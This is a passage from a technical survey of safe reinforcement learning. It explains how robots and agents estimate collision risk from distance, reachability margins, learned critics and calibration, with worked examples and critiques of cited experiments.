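Simsir and colleagues prove a general version of this. The accumulated value is at least the discounted number of future steps with a cost, and at most $1/(1-\gamma_c/\gamma)$ times that number. With their settings, this factor is 11. The proof assumes exact values for a fixed policy. In the experiments, a network learned the values from stored experience, so those values partly reflect how earlier versions of the agent behaved.

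They also prove that, as long as $\lambda$ stays below its cap, the average measured cost over $N$ updates during training exceeds the limit by at most $d(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_0)/(\eta N)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value of $\lambda$. This bound is loose. With the settings for one of the navigation tasks and one update after each of 3,000 full-length episodes, it allows an average cost of about 42, against a limit of 25.

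The tests covered ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four navigation tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach goals among eight forbidden circles or drive around a ring between two virtual walls. The other six tasks gave simulated walkers, runners and swimmers a speed limit. Exceeding that limit incurs a cost but is not a collision, and the cost does not depend on distance to a hazard, so only the navigation tasks provide direct evidence about how distance should count.

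On both ring tasks, RADPO had a higher average return and a lower average cost than every other safe-learning method tested. On both goal tasks, it had the highest average return. In four of the six speed-limit tasks, no other method beat it on return and cost together, but other methods did better on the ant and the hopper. Simsir and colleagues plot these results but give no table of returns and costs, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They also chose several settings separately for each task.

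The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, are more informative about distance. Each version used a $\beta$ that gave about the same average penalty. On the goal task, the car earned more reward but kept exceeding the limit when it was penalized only for actual costs. When an ordinary prediction of total discounted cost replaced the first-hit value, the car earned less and violated the limit more often. The full method stayed close to the limit. On the point robot's ring task, these three versions earned similar returns, and the full method had the fewest violations late in training. On the running task, the full method had the lowest cost but earned somewhat less return.

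Another version applied the penalty to the weighting of candidate actions instead of the reward. Its returns collapsed on both navigation tasks, and on the ring task they never recovered. Raising $\gamma_c$ lengthened the look-ahead and, as expected, made the agents more cautious. When $\beta$ was too large, the point robot failed to learn its goal task.

### Harm under the current policy or the best avoiding one

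A prediction of future collisions has to assume something about how the agent will behave. RADPO assumes that it will carry on roughly as before. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, define this quantity alongside an alternative. Let $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability of ever entering an unsafe state after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The alternative is the lowest such probability that any policy can achieve:

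$$\mu^{*}(s,a) = \min_{\pi}\,\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The collision probability under the best avoiding policy can differ completely from the probability under the agent's current policy. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall 15 metres away at 10 metres per second, and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Full braking stops it after 10 metres, so the collision probability under the best avoiding policy is 0. If the agent has not yet learned to brake, the probability under its current policy is 1.

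Expected harm must be calculated under the current policy if it is meant to forecast what will actually happen. The best avoiding policy is the right assumption when something else can take over, such as an emergency brake, because what matters then is whether a collision is still avoidable. The prediction should still use the fallback that the robot actually has. If a car's worn brake needs 20 metres to stop it, the prediction should use that distance, even if an ideal driver could avoid the collision from closer.

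During exploration, an inexperienced agent collides from almost anywhere near a hazard, so predictions under its own policy mark a lot of ground as dangerous even though the agent could cross it safely after some practice. If the agent then avoids that ground, it gets no new data to correct the predictions. Predictions under the best policy tend to be too optimistic. They rate the car as safe 11 metres from the wall, where it has a tenth of a second left to start braking.

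### Stopping distance sets the look-ahead

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if no collision has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not hit a pedestrian but can't stop in time. A planner has to detect such states before it enters them, so it has to look ahead at least as far as the car needs to stop.

At speed $v$ and with constant braking $b$, a car stops after $v/b$ seconds and $v^2/(2b)$ metres. With $b = 5$ m/s², a car at 10 metres per second needs 2 seconds and 10 metres. At 20 metres per second it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time but quadruples the stopping distance, so a warning distance that suits a slow car is too short for a fast one. Any delay before the brakes respond adds to both the time and the distance.

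The discount factor has to fit how far ahead the car must look. With ten decisions per second, the slow car has to react 20 steps before the collision and the fast car 40 steps before. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$, a collision that is sure to happen has a value of 0.12 at 20 steps but only 0.015 at 40, so the fast car gets a much weaker warning when it has to start braking.

Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty has to be to make up for such discounting. They assume that a collision follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, and that after a collision the agent pays a penalty $C$ at every later step. An unsafe action then earns at most the highest reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by the penalty forever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is always the better one if

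$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ has to exceed 0.11 if collisions follow within 10 steps, 0.49 for 40 steps and 6.5 for 200 steps. These numbers look small because the agent is penalized repeatedly, and the penalties add up to 100 times $C$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $C$ has to be about 67 for 40 steps.

The guarantee holds for an agent that finds the best policy in a deterministic world. If the agent uses a learned model, the model's set of possible next states must also always include the true one. In practice, Thomas and colleagues trained several models and averaged their predictions, because planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore.

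They tested this on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, for one robot, hitting its head on the ground. Looking 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 5 steps ahead. Over five runs per method, their agents reached similar or higher returns than agents without a model, with a fraction of the safety violations. However, the methods they compared against may have been short-sighted. The discount factor for collisions in those methods was tuned over 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the selected value was 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, a collision that is certain to happen 10 steps away has a value of 0.006.

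The model's errors also build up over more steps when the look-ahead is longer. A robot that takes a long time to stop therefore needs a more accurate model or a lower speed.

### Danger radius, time to collision and closest approach

Many methods use distance directly instead of estimating collision probability. The simplest treat a state as dangerous if it lies within a fixed radius of a hazard. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) measures this radius in time steps and calls it the "fear radius". After each catastrophe, the software labels the states within that many steps before it as dangerous and earlier states as safe, and a classifier learns to tell them apart.

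Counting distance in steps is better than counting it in metres because a fast agent gets its warning farther from the hazard. But every state inside the radius gets the same label. With a radius of 20 steps, a state 19 steps before the collision counts as much as one just before it. Hazards outside the radius don't count at all, so hazard A above has no effect until the agent has covered half the distance to it. The radius therefore has to exceed the longest stopping time the agent could need.

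Time to collision replaces the sharp cutoff with a continuous number, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. An obstacle 10 metres ahead that approaches at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, and one that moves away triggers no warning. The measure can still be misleading because it doesn't show whether the obstacle will hit the robot or pass beside it.

The closest point of approach adds this missing piece. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, use it to teach a drone to avoid moving obstacles. If $\mathbf p$ is the obstacle's position relative to the drone and $\mathbf v$ its relative velocity, and if the velocity stays constant, the two are closest at time

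$$t^{*} = -\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf v}{\|\mathbf v\|^2}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The software limits this time to the range from 0 to a short horizon, which gives $\hat t$, and computes the miss distance $d^{*} = \|\mathbf p + \hat t\,\mathbf v\|$. If the miss distance is below a safety radius $r$, the risk score is

$$R = e^{-\alpha \hat t}\left(1-\frac{d^{*}}{r}\right)^{2}$$

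and otherwise it is 0. Suppose an obstacle is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, and comes straight back at 5 metres per second. It will pass 1 metre away in 2 seconds. With $r = 2$ metres and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the score is 0.37 × 0.25, or 0.09. If the obstacle were on a direct course, the score would be 0.37.

The exponential plays the same role as the discount factor. At ten steps per second, $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The squared term stands in for the collision probability, but its shape was chosen, not measured. The formula also gives odd results for receding obstacles. Their closest approach lies in the past, so the software sets $\hat t$ to 0. An obstacle 1 metre away and receding scores 0.25, more than the approaching obstacle in the example.

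The method computes these scores in simulation for each direction around the drone, using every obstacle's true motion. A network learns to predict the scores from the last 15 depth images, and the drone uses these predictions in flight. Mei and colleagues tested it in simulated corridors of 30 by 10 metres, with obstacles moving at 1 to 5 metres per second. With 10 fixed and 10 moving obstacles, 95% of flights succeeded, against 90% for the best competing method. With 25 of each, 55% succeeded, against 40%. Removing the risk prediction lowered the success rate from 55% to 40% in that setting, and from 50% to 30% with 35 moving obstacles.

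Each success rate comes from only 20 flights, so 55% against 40% is a difference of 11 successes to 8, which could easily be chance, although the difference went in the same direction in each of these comparisons. The drone also flew among trees and pedestrians outside the simulator, but Mei and colleagues give no success rate for those flights. They name the formula's assumption of constant velocity as a limitation. The simulated obstacles moved back and forth, so the assumption was false whenever one turned round.

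### Computing the worst future margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, asks how close the agent will come to a hazard if it does its best to stay away. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, positive outside all hazards and negative inside one. The method computes

$$V(x,T) = \max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{0\le t\le T}\;\ell(x_t)$$

which is the smallest margin over the next $T$ seconds under the best possible control. For the car that drives at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from a wall, the answer over a few seconds is 5 metres. At 20 metres per second the car hits the wall however hard it brakes, so it has no positive margin left. Stopping distance is thus already part of the result, which is the main advantage over a plain distance reading.

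If wind or another disturbance affects the robot, the standard version assumes the worst disturbance within given limits at every moment. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that this can make the results too cautious. The usual algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it divides the state space into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In practice it has handled at most six variables. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks that learn the margin from experience, in some cases with more than 100 variables.

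In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the worst future safety margin under a robot's current policy. If safe states have positive margins, this value satisfies $V(x_t) = \min\{\ell(x_t),\, V(x_{t+1})\}$, where $\ell(x_t)$ is the margin at the current state. When an algorithm looks only one step ahead, each update carries information about a fall only to the state one step earlier. The new method looks ahead a random number of steps $n$, on average $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the smallest margin along the way. With probability $\delta^n$, it also includes the network's estimate for the last state in this minimum.

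The main experiments set both $\lambda$ and $\delta$ to 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 100 steps. Each full round of exact updates would then roughly halve the error in the old estimates, while a round of one-step updates with the same $\delta$ would remove only 1% of it.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, in simulation and in a laboratory where people pushed it or threw balls at it. They trained the networks only in simulation. The table compares the method at $\lambda = 0.99$ with an older one-step method. Warning time is the share of the time before an accident that remained after the first alarm. Missed danger is the share of states that the network classified as safe although an accident followed.

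| Test | Warning time, new method | Warning time, one-step | Missed danger, new method | Missed danger, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Real robot, pushes | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

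An alarm that is always on would score perfectly on both measures. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the error in the predicted margin. This error was lower than the one-step method's in every test, though only slightly for moving obstacles in simulation.

The results for pushes support one argument for discounting, that long forecasts lose their advantage when sensor noise makes the future hard to predict. In simulation, looking ahead 2 steps gave much less warning than looking ahead 100. On the real robot, which relied on its own noisy sensors, looking ahead 2 steps gave slightly more warning (84% against 81%), although the difference is well within the spread of the results. Even the better method missed about three in ten dangerous states when people threw balls, which would be far too many for a safety system to rely on that method alone.

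Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, learn the margin under the best control. Normally this margin has to be recomputed from scratch whenever an obstacle moves. They instead train one network that takes the layout of nearby obstacles as an input, and they prove how near an obstacle has to be to affect the margin.

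The proof starts by capping the margin at a small positive number $c$, so that every distance above $c$ counts as $c$. This does not change which states are safe. A robot with top speed $v$ can travel at most $vT$ in $T$ seconds, so an obstacle farther away than $vT + c$ stays more than $c$ away throughout. The network can ignore such an obstacle because it can't lower the capped margin. With a top speed of 2 metres per second, a horizon of 3 seconds and a cap of 0.5 metres, the limit is 6.5 metres. This limit follows from the robot's speed and the length of the forecast, unlike a hand-picked danger radius. It assumes that obstacles stand still. For moving obstacles, it would also have to include the distance they can cover.

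Jang and Xiao also train the network to label states conservatively. The training objective favours labelling as many states safe as possible, but it penalises outputs that violate a condition that rules out labelling unsafe states as safe. On a simulated car in nine obstacle settings, the network labelled no unsafe states as safe and caused no collisions, and it recognised between 97% and nearly 100% of the safe states. Each of the six competing methods had collisions in at least one setting, and their worst collision rates ranged from 0.6% to 14.6%.

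The network accepts at most six obstacles at a time, and software merges any others into larger ones. Its only failures came in three crowded settings where obstacles were merged. A simulated drone with ten state variables collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, less often in every setting than with either competing method. The tradeoff was caution, since among dense obstacles the network identified only 79% of the states that a search had shown to be safe. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because the network satisfies the condition only approximately.

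### What a margin leaves out

The margin, which is how close the agent plans to come to a hazard, doesn't determine how likely a collision is. If a robot plans to pass a pillar with 50 centimetres to spare and its position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the chance of contact is about 1 in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, it is 16%. Assuming the worst disturbance doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for how often disturbances occur, so a gust that blows once a year counts as much as one that blows every minute.

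Distance also doesn't measure how much damage a hazard could do. A robot that keeps half a metre from everything wastes space near a cushion and takes too much risk near a stairwell.

The agent can still use a margin to estimate the conditional collision probability, which it then multiplies by the damage. Suppose the standard deviation of the position error is 20 centimetres and the robot accepts an expected harm of 0.01 hours of repair per pass. If the damage from hitting an obstacle would take 2 hours to repair, the robot can accept a collision probability of 0.005, which requires a planned margin of 52 centimetres. If the damage would take 200 hours to repair, the robot can accept a probability of only 0.00005, which requires 78 centimetres. The margin grows by only 50% when the damage is 100 times greater, as long as large position errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies.

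## How can an agent learn its chance of collision?

The simplest way to estimate a conditional collision probability is to count how often the agent reached the hazard and how often it then collided. But the agent has fewer collisions to learn from as it gets safer.

Suppose a delivery robot has driven past an open stairwell 300 times without falling in. Dividing falls by passes gives a collision probability of 0, which is surely too low. If the true probability were 1% per pass and the passes were independent, the chance of 300 safe passes would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. We can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 1%. If repairs after a fall take 200 hours, the expected harm per pass could be anything from 0 to about 2 hours. The upper limit on the probability is roughly 3 divided by the number of passes when all of them are safe, so lowering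 it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 safe passes.

Counting also treats all passes alike, but a fast pass close to the edge is more dangerous than a slow one along the wall. Learning methods instead predict collisions from what the agent observes and does, so experience with one hazard helps with similar ones. These methods still need examples of collisions, or a prior guess in their place.

### Predicting collisions from images and planned actions

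*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) uses supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. A neural network takes a camera image and a planned series of movements, and predicts whether the robot will collide while carrying them out. Software can easily label the examples by cutting past runs into short stretches and marking each one 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't.

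A single network can give a confident answer about an image unlike anything in its training data. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and also switched off random units in each network while it made predictions. This produces many scores $f$ for the same input. The scores tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little, so their spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method adds the spread to the average score before turning it into a probability:

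$$\tilde P = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + k\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\right), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

The setting $k$ determines how cautious the estimate is. With an average score of −3, the plain probability is 0.05. With $k = 1$, a standard deviation of 0.2 raises it to 0.06, and one of 2 raises it to 0.27. The method measures the spread before applying $L$ because $L$ flattens out near 0 and 1, which would hide the disagreement.

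The planner multiplies this probability by a collision penalty proportional to the square of the speed. The robot therefore drives slowly wherever the networks disagree, and its early collisions are mostly gentle. Those collisions supply the data it needs to drive faster later.

Kahn and colleagues simulated a drone that had to fly past a single cylinder at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. They ran each experiment five times, with 20 rounds of 20 flights per run. When the planner ignored uncertainty, the drone came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. With the uncertainty term, it crashed at lower speeds. When $k$ was too large, the drone learned slowly and never reached the best performance.

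The spread used in the uncertainty term seems to have carried information about where the drone was likely to crash, rather than only making it more cautious everywhere. The team tested this by replacing the spread with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but greatly reduced performance.

The tests on real robots were small. A drone learned to fly around one obstacle, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software counted each takeover as a collision. The uncertainty term reduced collisions, especially fast ones, but the drone learned more slowly. A small car learned from about 15 minutes of driving per experiment and was allowed to hit things at full speed. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with the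 uncertainty term than without it, but each version had only two experiments, so this difference could be due to chance. After training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs. Kahn and colleagues did not compare the predicted probabilities with actual collision rates, so these results give little evidence of how accurate the predictions were.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives some later evidence that disagreement between networks is a useful warning. In a typical failure at balancing a pole on a cart, the networks disagreed strongly just before the mistake, probably because they had seen few similar states in training. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on training before exploration began. The agent made no mistakes in three runs with the best pretrained safety policy, and more than 25 with the worst. But agreement does not prove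 safety, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same error.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning lets an agent update its collision estimate without waiting to see whether it collides. Suppose the estimate for the current state is 0.1. The agent takes one step without a collision and arrives in a state with an estimate of 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the first estimate moves halfway towards the second:

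$$0.1 + 0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.25$$

The agent could instead wait until the end of the run and use the outcome, 1 for a collision and 0 for none. The new estimate would be 0.55 after a collision and 0.05 otherwise. If 0.4 is the true probability in the second state, these two results average 0.25, the same as the one-step update. Temporal-difference learning is less noisy, so it usually needs less data. But if 0.4 is wrong, the error spreads to the earlier state.

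The discounted first-hit value in the previous section comes from updates of this kind, but it combines the chance and the timing of a collision in one number. Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, keep the two apart. Their method, CollisionPro, has 20 outputs, which predict the probability of a collision within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on up to 2 seconds. If $p_i(s)$ is the probability of a collision within $i$ steps of state $s$, the basic update is

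$$p_i(s_t) \leftarrow p_i(s_t) + \alpha\left[c_{t+1} + p_{i-1}(s_{t+1}) - p_i(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $c_{t+1}$ is 1 if the agent collides on the next step and 0 otherwise. A collision ends the run, so the second term is then 0. Each output learns from the next shorter one, and the first output learns only from actual collisions. A single 2-second output couldn't learn from itself, because its prediction one step later would cover events up to 2.1 seconds from now. The full method averages over targets from one to ten steps ahead.

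The difference between two outputs is the probability that the collision comes between their time limits. If the probability is 5% within 1 second and 20% within 2 seconds, there is a 15% chance that the collision comes between 1 and 2 seconds from now.

The training data came from 2,000 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator, where many of the other cars sped or ignored traffic lights. Of these episodes, 744 ended in a collision, which would be unacceptable with real cars. Most moments in the data were still uneventful, so the software sampled collision-related moments ten times as often as others and gave each a tenth of the weight. Without the lower weight, a true probability of 1% would be estimated at about 9%.

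Steinecker and colleagues then tested the network on 50 collisions that were not in its training data. The table shows how often the 2-second probability was above a given threshold as the collision approached.

| Time before the collision | Threshold 0.0125 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

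The table doesn't show how often the probability exceeds these thresholds without a collision following. Steinecker and colleagues argue that such cases are not errors, since a 20% chance of a collision usually ends without one. That is true of a single prediction, but over many predictions of 20%, about a fifth should end in a collision. The researchers found no lasting bias in the average difference between predictions and outcomes, but predictions that are too high in some situations and too low in others can cancel out in that average.

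They also suggest collecting more examples of collisions by choosing difficult conditions, such as complex junctions or bad weather. In their view this would not distort the probabilities, because each prediction depends on the situation and not on the overall collision rate. This holds only if the network can detect what makes the situation difficult. Their network's input was a simplified map from above, on which a wet road looks the same as a dry one, so after training in the rain it would overestimate the chance of collision on dry days.

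### Overestimating on purpose

If an estimate is going to be wrong, too high is usually safer than too low. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build this into a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future collisions from a state and an action. Their critic $Q$ needs no map of hazards and no measure of distance, only a signal of 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. It learns by temporal differences, with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

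$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the weight of the extra term, which pushes estimates down for actions in the stored data and up for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. The two effects cancel when the policy chooses an action about as often as it appears in the data, but the estimate rises when the policy favours an action that the agent has rarely tried.

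The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If every action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also describe a version that always draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. In that version the threshold has no effect, because the agent takes the same action whether or not it passes.

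The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 3\%$ and $\hat V = 1\%$, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate rises above $\chi$, the threshold becomes negative and no action can meet it. At every step, the agent then takes the least risky of the actions it has drawn, until the failure rate falls back below $\chi$.

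The tests covered five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without moving it out of bounds in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. One of those earlier methods used the disagreement among 20 networks, as Kahn's robots had with a smaller ensemble. That method also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

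Even with the limit set to 0, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures, because the critic was inaccurate at the start. The failure rate fell below the limit only after about 500 episodes. They plotted failure rates during training but did not check the critic's estimates against the true probabilities.

Deliberately overestimating the chance of collision is useful for rejecting actions, but less useful for calculating expected harm. The amount of overestimation varies between actions, so multiplying the estimates by damage can rank hazards wrongly. For example, an unfamiliar route past a cushion could appear worse than a familiar route past a stairwell.

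### Keeping counts of what each action does

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that can see which nearby states are dangerous but doesn't know exactly where its actions will take it. For every state and action, the agent keeps a count $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$. The counts include some invented observations at the start, called the prior, which express what the designer already assumes. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the counts, the estimated probability of moving to state $j$ and the variance of that estimate are

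$$\bar p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_j) = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

Suppose an action has five possible outcomes, one of them dangerous, and each starts with a count of 1. The estimated probability of the dangerous outcome is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.16. After 20 safe outcomes, the estimate and its standard deviation are both 0.04.

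To look several steps ahead, the method gives every dangerous state a risk of 1. In any other state, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their estimated probabilities. The method assumes that the agent will take the action with the lowest expected risk at each later state, so the result is the probability of collision under the best avoidance policy that the agent knows of. The method also calculates how sensitive the total risk is to small changes in each transition probability, and combines these sensitivities with the variances of those probabilities to approximate the variance $V$ of the total risk.

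The mean risk $\bar\rho$ and its variance then give an upper limit on the risk at confidence level $C$, from a general result in statistics called Cantelli's inequality:

$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}$$

At 90% confidence, the limit is the mean plus three standard deviations. In the example, it is 0.69 at the start and about 0.16 after 20 safe outcomes. After 300 safe outcomes, the limit at 95% confidence is 1.8%, compared with about 1% from the direct calculation for the stairwell. Cantelli's inequality gives a looser limit because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

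The agent may choose only actions with $\Phi$ below a set maximum. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. The required confidence falls each time the agent returns to a state, so it gradually tries more actions.

Mitta and colleagues tested this on a simulated slippery bridge, a grid of 400 squares on which 4% of moves went in a random wrong direction. They compared three priors. The uninformative prior gave every outcome the same count, the weak prior gave the intended move 12 counts to 1 for each other outcome, and the accurate prior gave it 96 counts to 1, which matches the true probabilities. They averaged the results over ten agents.

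| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Safe crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| None (ordinary learning with a penalty) | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

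With the same 1% limit, the agent had fewer failures using the weak prior than using the accurate one. The weak prior puts the chance of each particular slip at 6.25% rather than the true 1%, so the agent avoided squares next to the water. With the accurate prior, it could use those squares, and because a 1% risk per move adds up over many moves, it needed a stricter limit.

With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit raised failures from 11% to 28% of episodes. At first every action near a danger looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent kept repeating it. In one square, the agent kept choosing to stay in place until it slipped.

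In a simulated Pac-Man game with about 4,000 states, an agent that looked two steps ahead failed 77 times before it won more than 75% of its episodes. An agent that looked three steps ahead failed 68 times. An ordinary learning agent lost all 1,500 of its episodes. Each result comes from only one agent. Mitta and colleagues also note that looking farther ahead raises the risk estimates, which may have helped just by making the agent more cautious.

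The estimated risk provably converges to the true risk if the agent tries every reachable action in every reachable state infinitely often. But a safe agent avoids some of those actions, so its estimates for them can stay wrong. The experiments count failures but do not measure how accurate the risk estimates were. The method also needs separate counts for every state and action, which is practical on a small grid but not with camera images.

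### Softer labels near obstacles

Yes-or-no collision labels do not distinguish a near miss from a pass at a safe distance. In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a drone that searches a building for the place shown in a photograph. Their network predicts collisions from the planned movement and 16 depth readings. When they trained it only on whether the drone collided, its predictions did not change smoothly with distance, so the drone got no gradual warning as it approached a wall.

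They added a second, soft label that depends only on the smallest depth reading $d$:

$$c_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\beta-d)}}$$

The readings are scaled so that 1 means 3 metres, so $\beta = 0.3$ is 0.9 metres. The soft label is 0.12 at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 0.9 metres and 0.79 at 0.5 metres. Training used equal parts soft and yes-or-no labels. The soft labels make the output change smoothly, and the network learns from the yes-or-no labels that the same distance is more dangerous when the drone is flying towards the wall than when it is turning away.

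The output is then no longer a collision probability. Suppose the true chance of a collision at 0.9 metres is 2%. A network that fits both kinds of label equally well would output about 0.26, halfway between 0.02 and 0.5. That output is good enough for deciding when to slow down, but multiplying it by the damage would overstate the expected harm by a factor of 13.

Yan and colleagues let the drone collide freely during training because it took place in simulation, where collisions did no damage. They deliberately left safety out of this stage because it would have made narrow rooms harder to explore. The trained predictor corrects the drone's movements during flight when its output exceeds 0.5. In 90 simulated flights around poles, at a target speed of 0.25 metres per second, the drone reached its goal without a collision 87 times. The three failures came mainly from inaccurate predictions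 that made the drone react too late. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The team also flew a real drone but gives no success rate for those flights.

### When a prediction of 10% means 10%

A predictor is calibrated if collisions follow about 10% of its 10% predictions, 30% of its 30% predictions, and so on. To check this, a tester groups similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of cases that ended in a collision. The average gap between the two, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

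Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If a robot collides on 5% of its trips, a predictor that always outputs 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous trips from safe ones. A score that ranks situations perfectly by risk can still be badly calibrated, which may be good enough for a safety filter but not for estimating expected harm. *EigenSafe* (2025) raises a related objection to many learned safety critics, which output safety margins or other scores that don't correspond to a probability of staying safe.

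*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) measured calibration for two simulated cars and a simulated cart with a pole, all steered from camera images. The uncalibrated chances of staying safe were typically too extreme, meaning too high when above one half and too low when below it. A common remedy is isotonic regression, which replaces each raw prediction with how often the system stayed safe after similar predictions, while keeping the predictions in order. Corrections of this kind consistently reduced the calibration error, even for predictions far into the future.

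These corrections also need data. If a predictor is calibrated, 1,000 cases with a predicted collision probability of 1% should include about 10 collisions, give or take 3. At a predicted probability of 0.01%, it would take about 100,000 cases to get the same number. Very low predictions are therefore the hardest to check, and they matter most for very damaging hazards.

Robots that plan their paths with explicit collision probabilities have similar problems. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), several studies found far fewer collisions than the planners' limits allowed, so the robots were more cautious than necessary. In the extreme case, a robot finds every path too risky and stops moving. Predicted collision probabilities that are too low let the robot take more risk than its designers allowed.

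Vague information can also make a path look safer than it is. If a pillar stands somewhere within a strip 10 metres wide, a path 1 metre wide has about a 10% chance of hitting it. If a worse sensor can only narrow the pillar's location to a strip 100 metres wide, the calculated chance drops to 1%, and the path may fall below a risk limit that it exceeded before. Both numbers can be calibrated, but the robot with the worse sensor should locate the pillar more precisely before it speeds up.

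### When the policy changes

A predictor that is accurate under one policy can be wrong under the next, even if the surroundings stay the same. For example, suppose a robot that takes an icy ramp at full speed slides off 20% of the time. If it learns to slow down halfway down the ramp, the true probability falls to 2%, but a predictor trained on the earlier runs still gives 20% at the top. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous. This can happen when a robot that has learned at walking pace speeds up because its estimated risk is low, since its predictor may have no data about fast driving.

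The effect of a change in policy depends on what the method learns. CollisionPro predicts what will happen if the car continues to drive as it did in the training data, so any change in driving style can make its predictions wrong. Kahn's network takes the planned movements as an input, so it can assess a new plan as long as the data contain similar movements in similar places. The transition counts of Mitta and colleagues depend least on the policy, because a floor is equally slippery whatever the agent does. The agent can use the same counts to recalculate its risk under a new policy.

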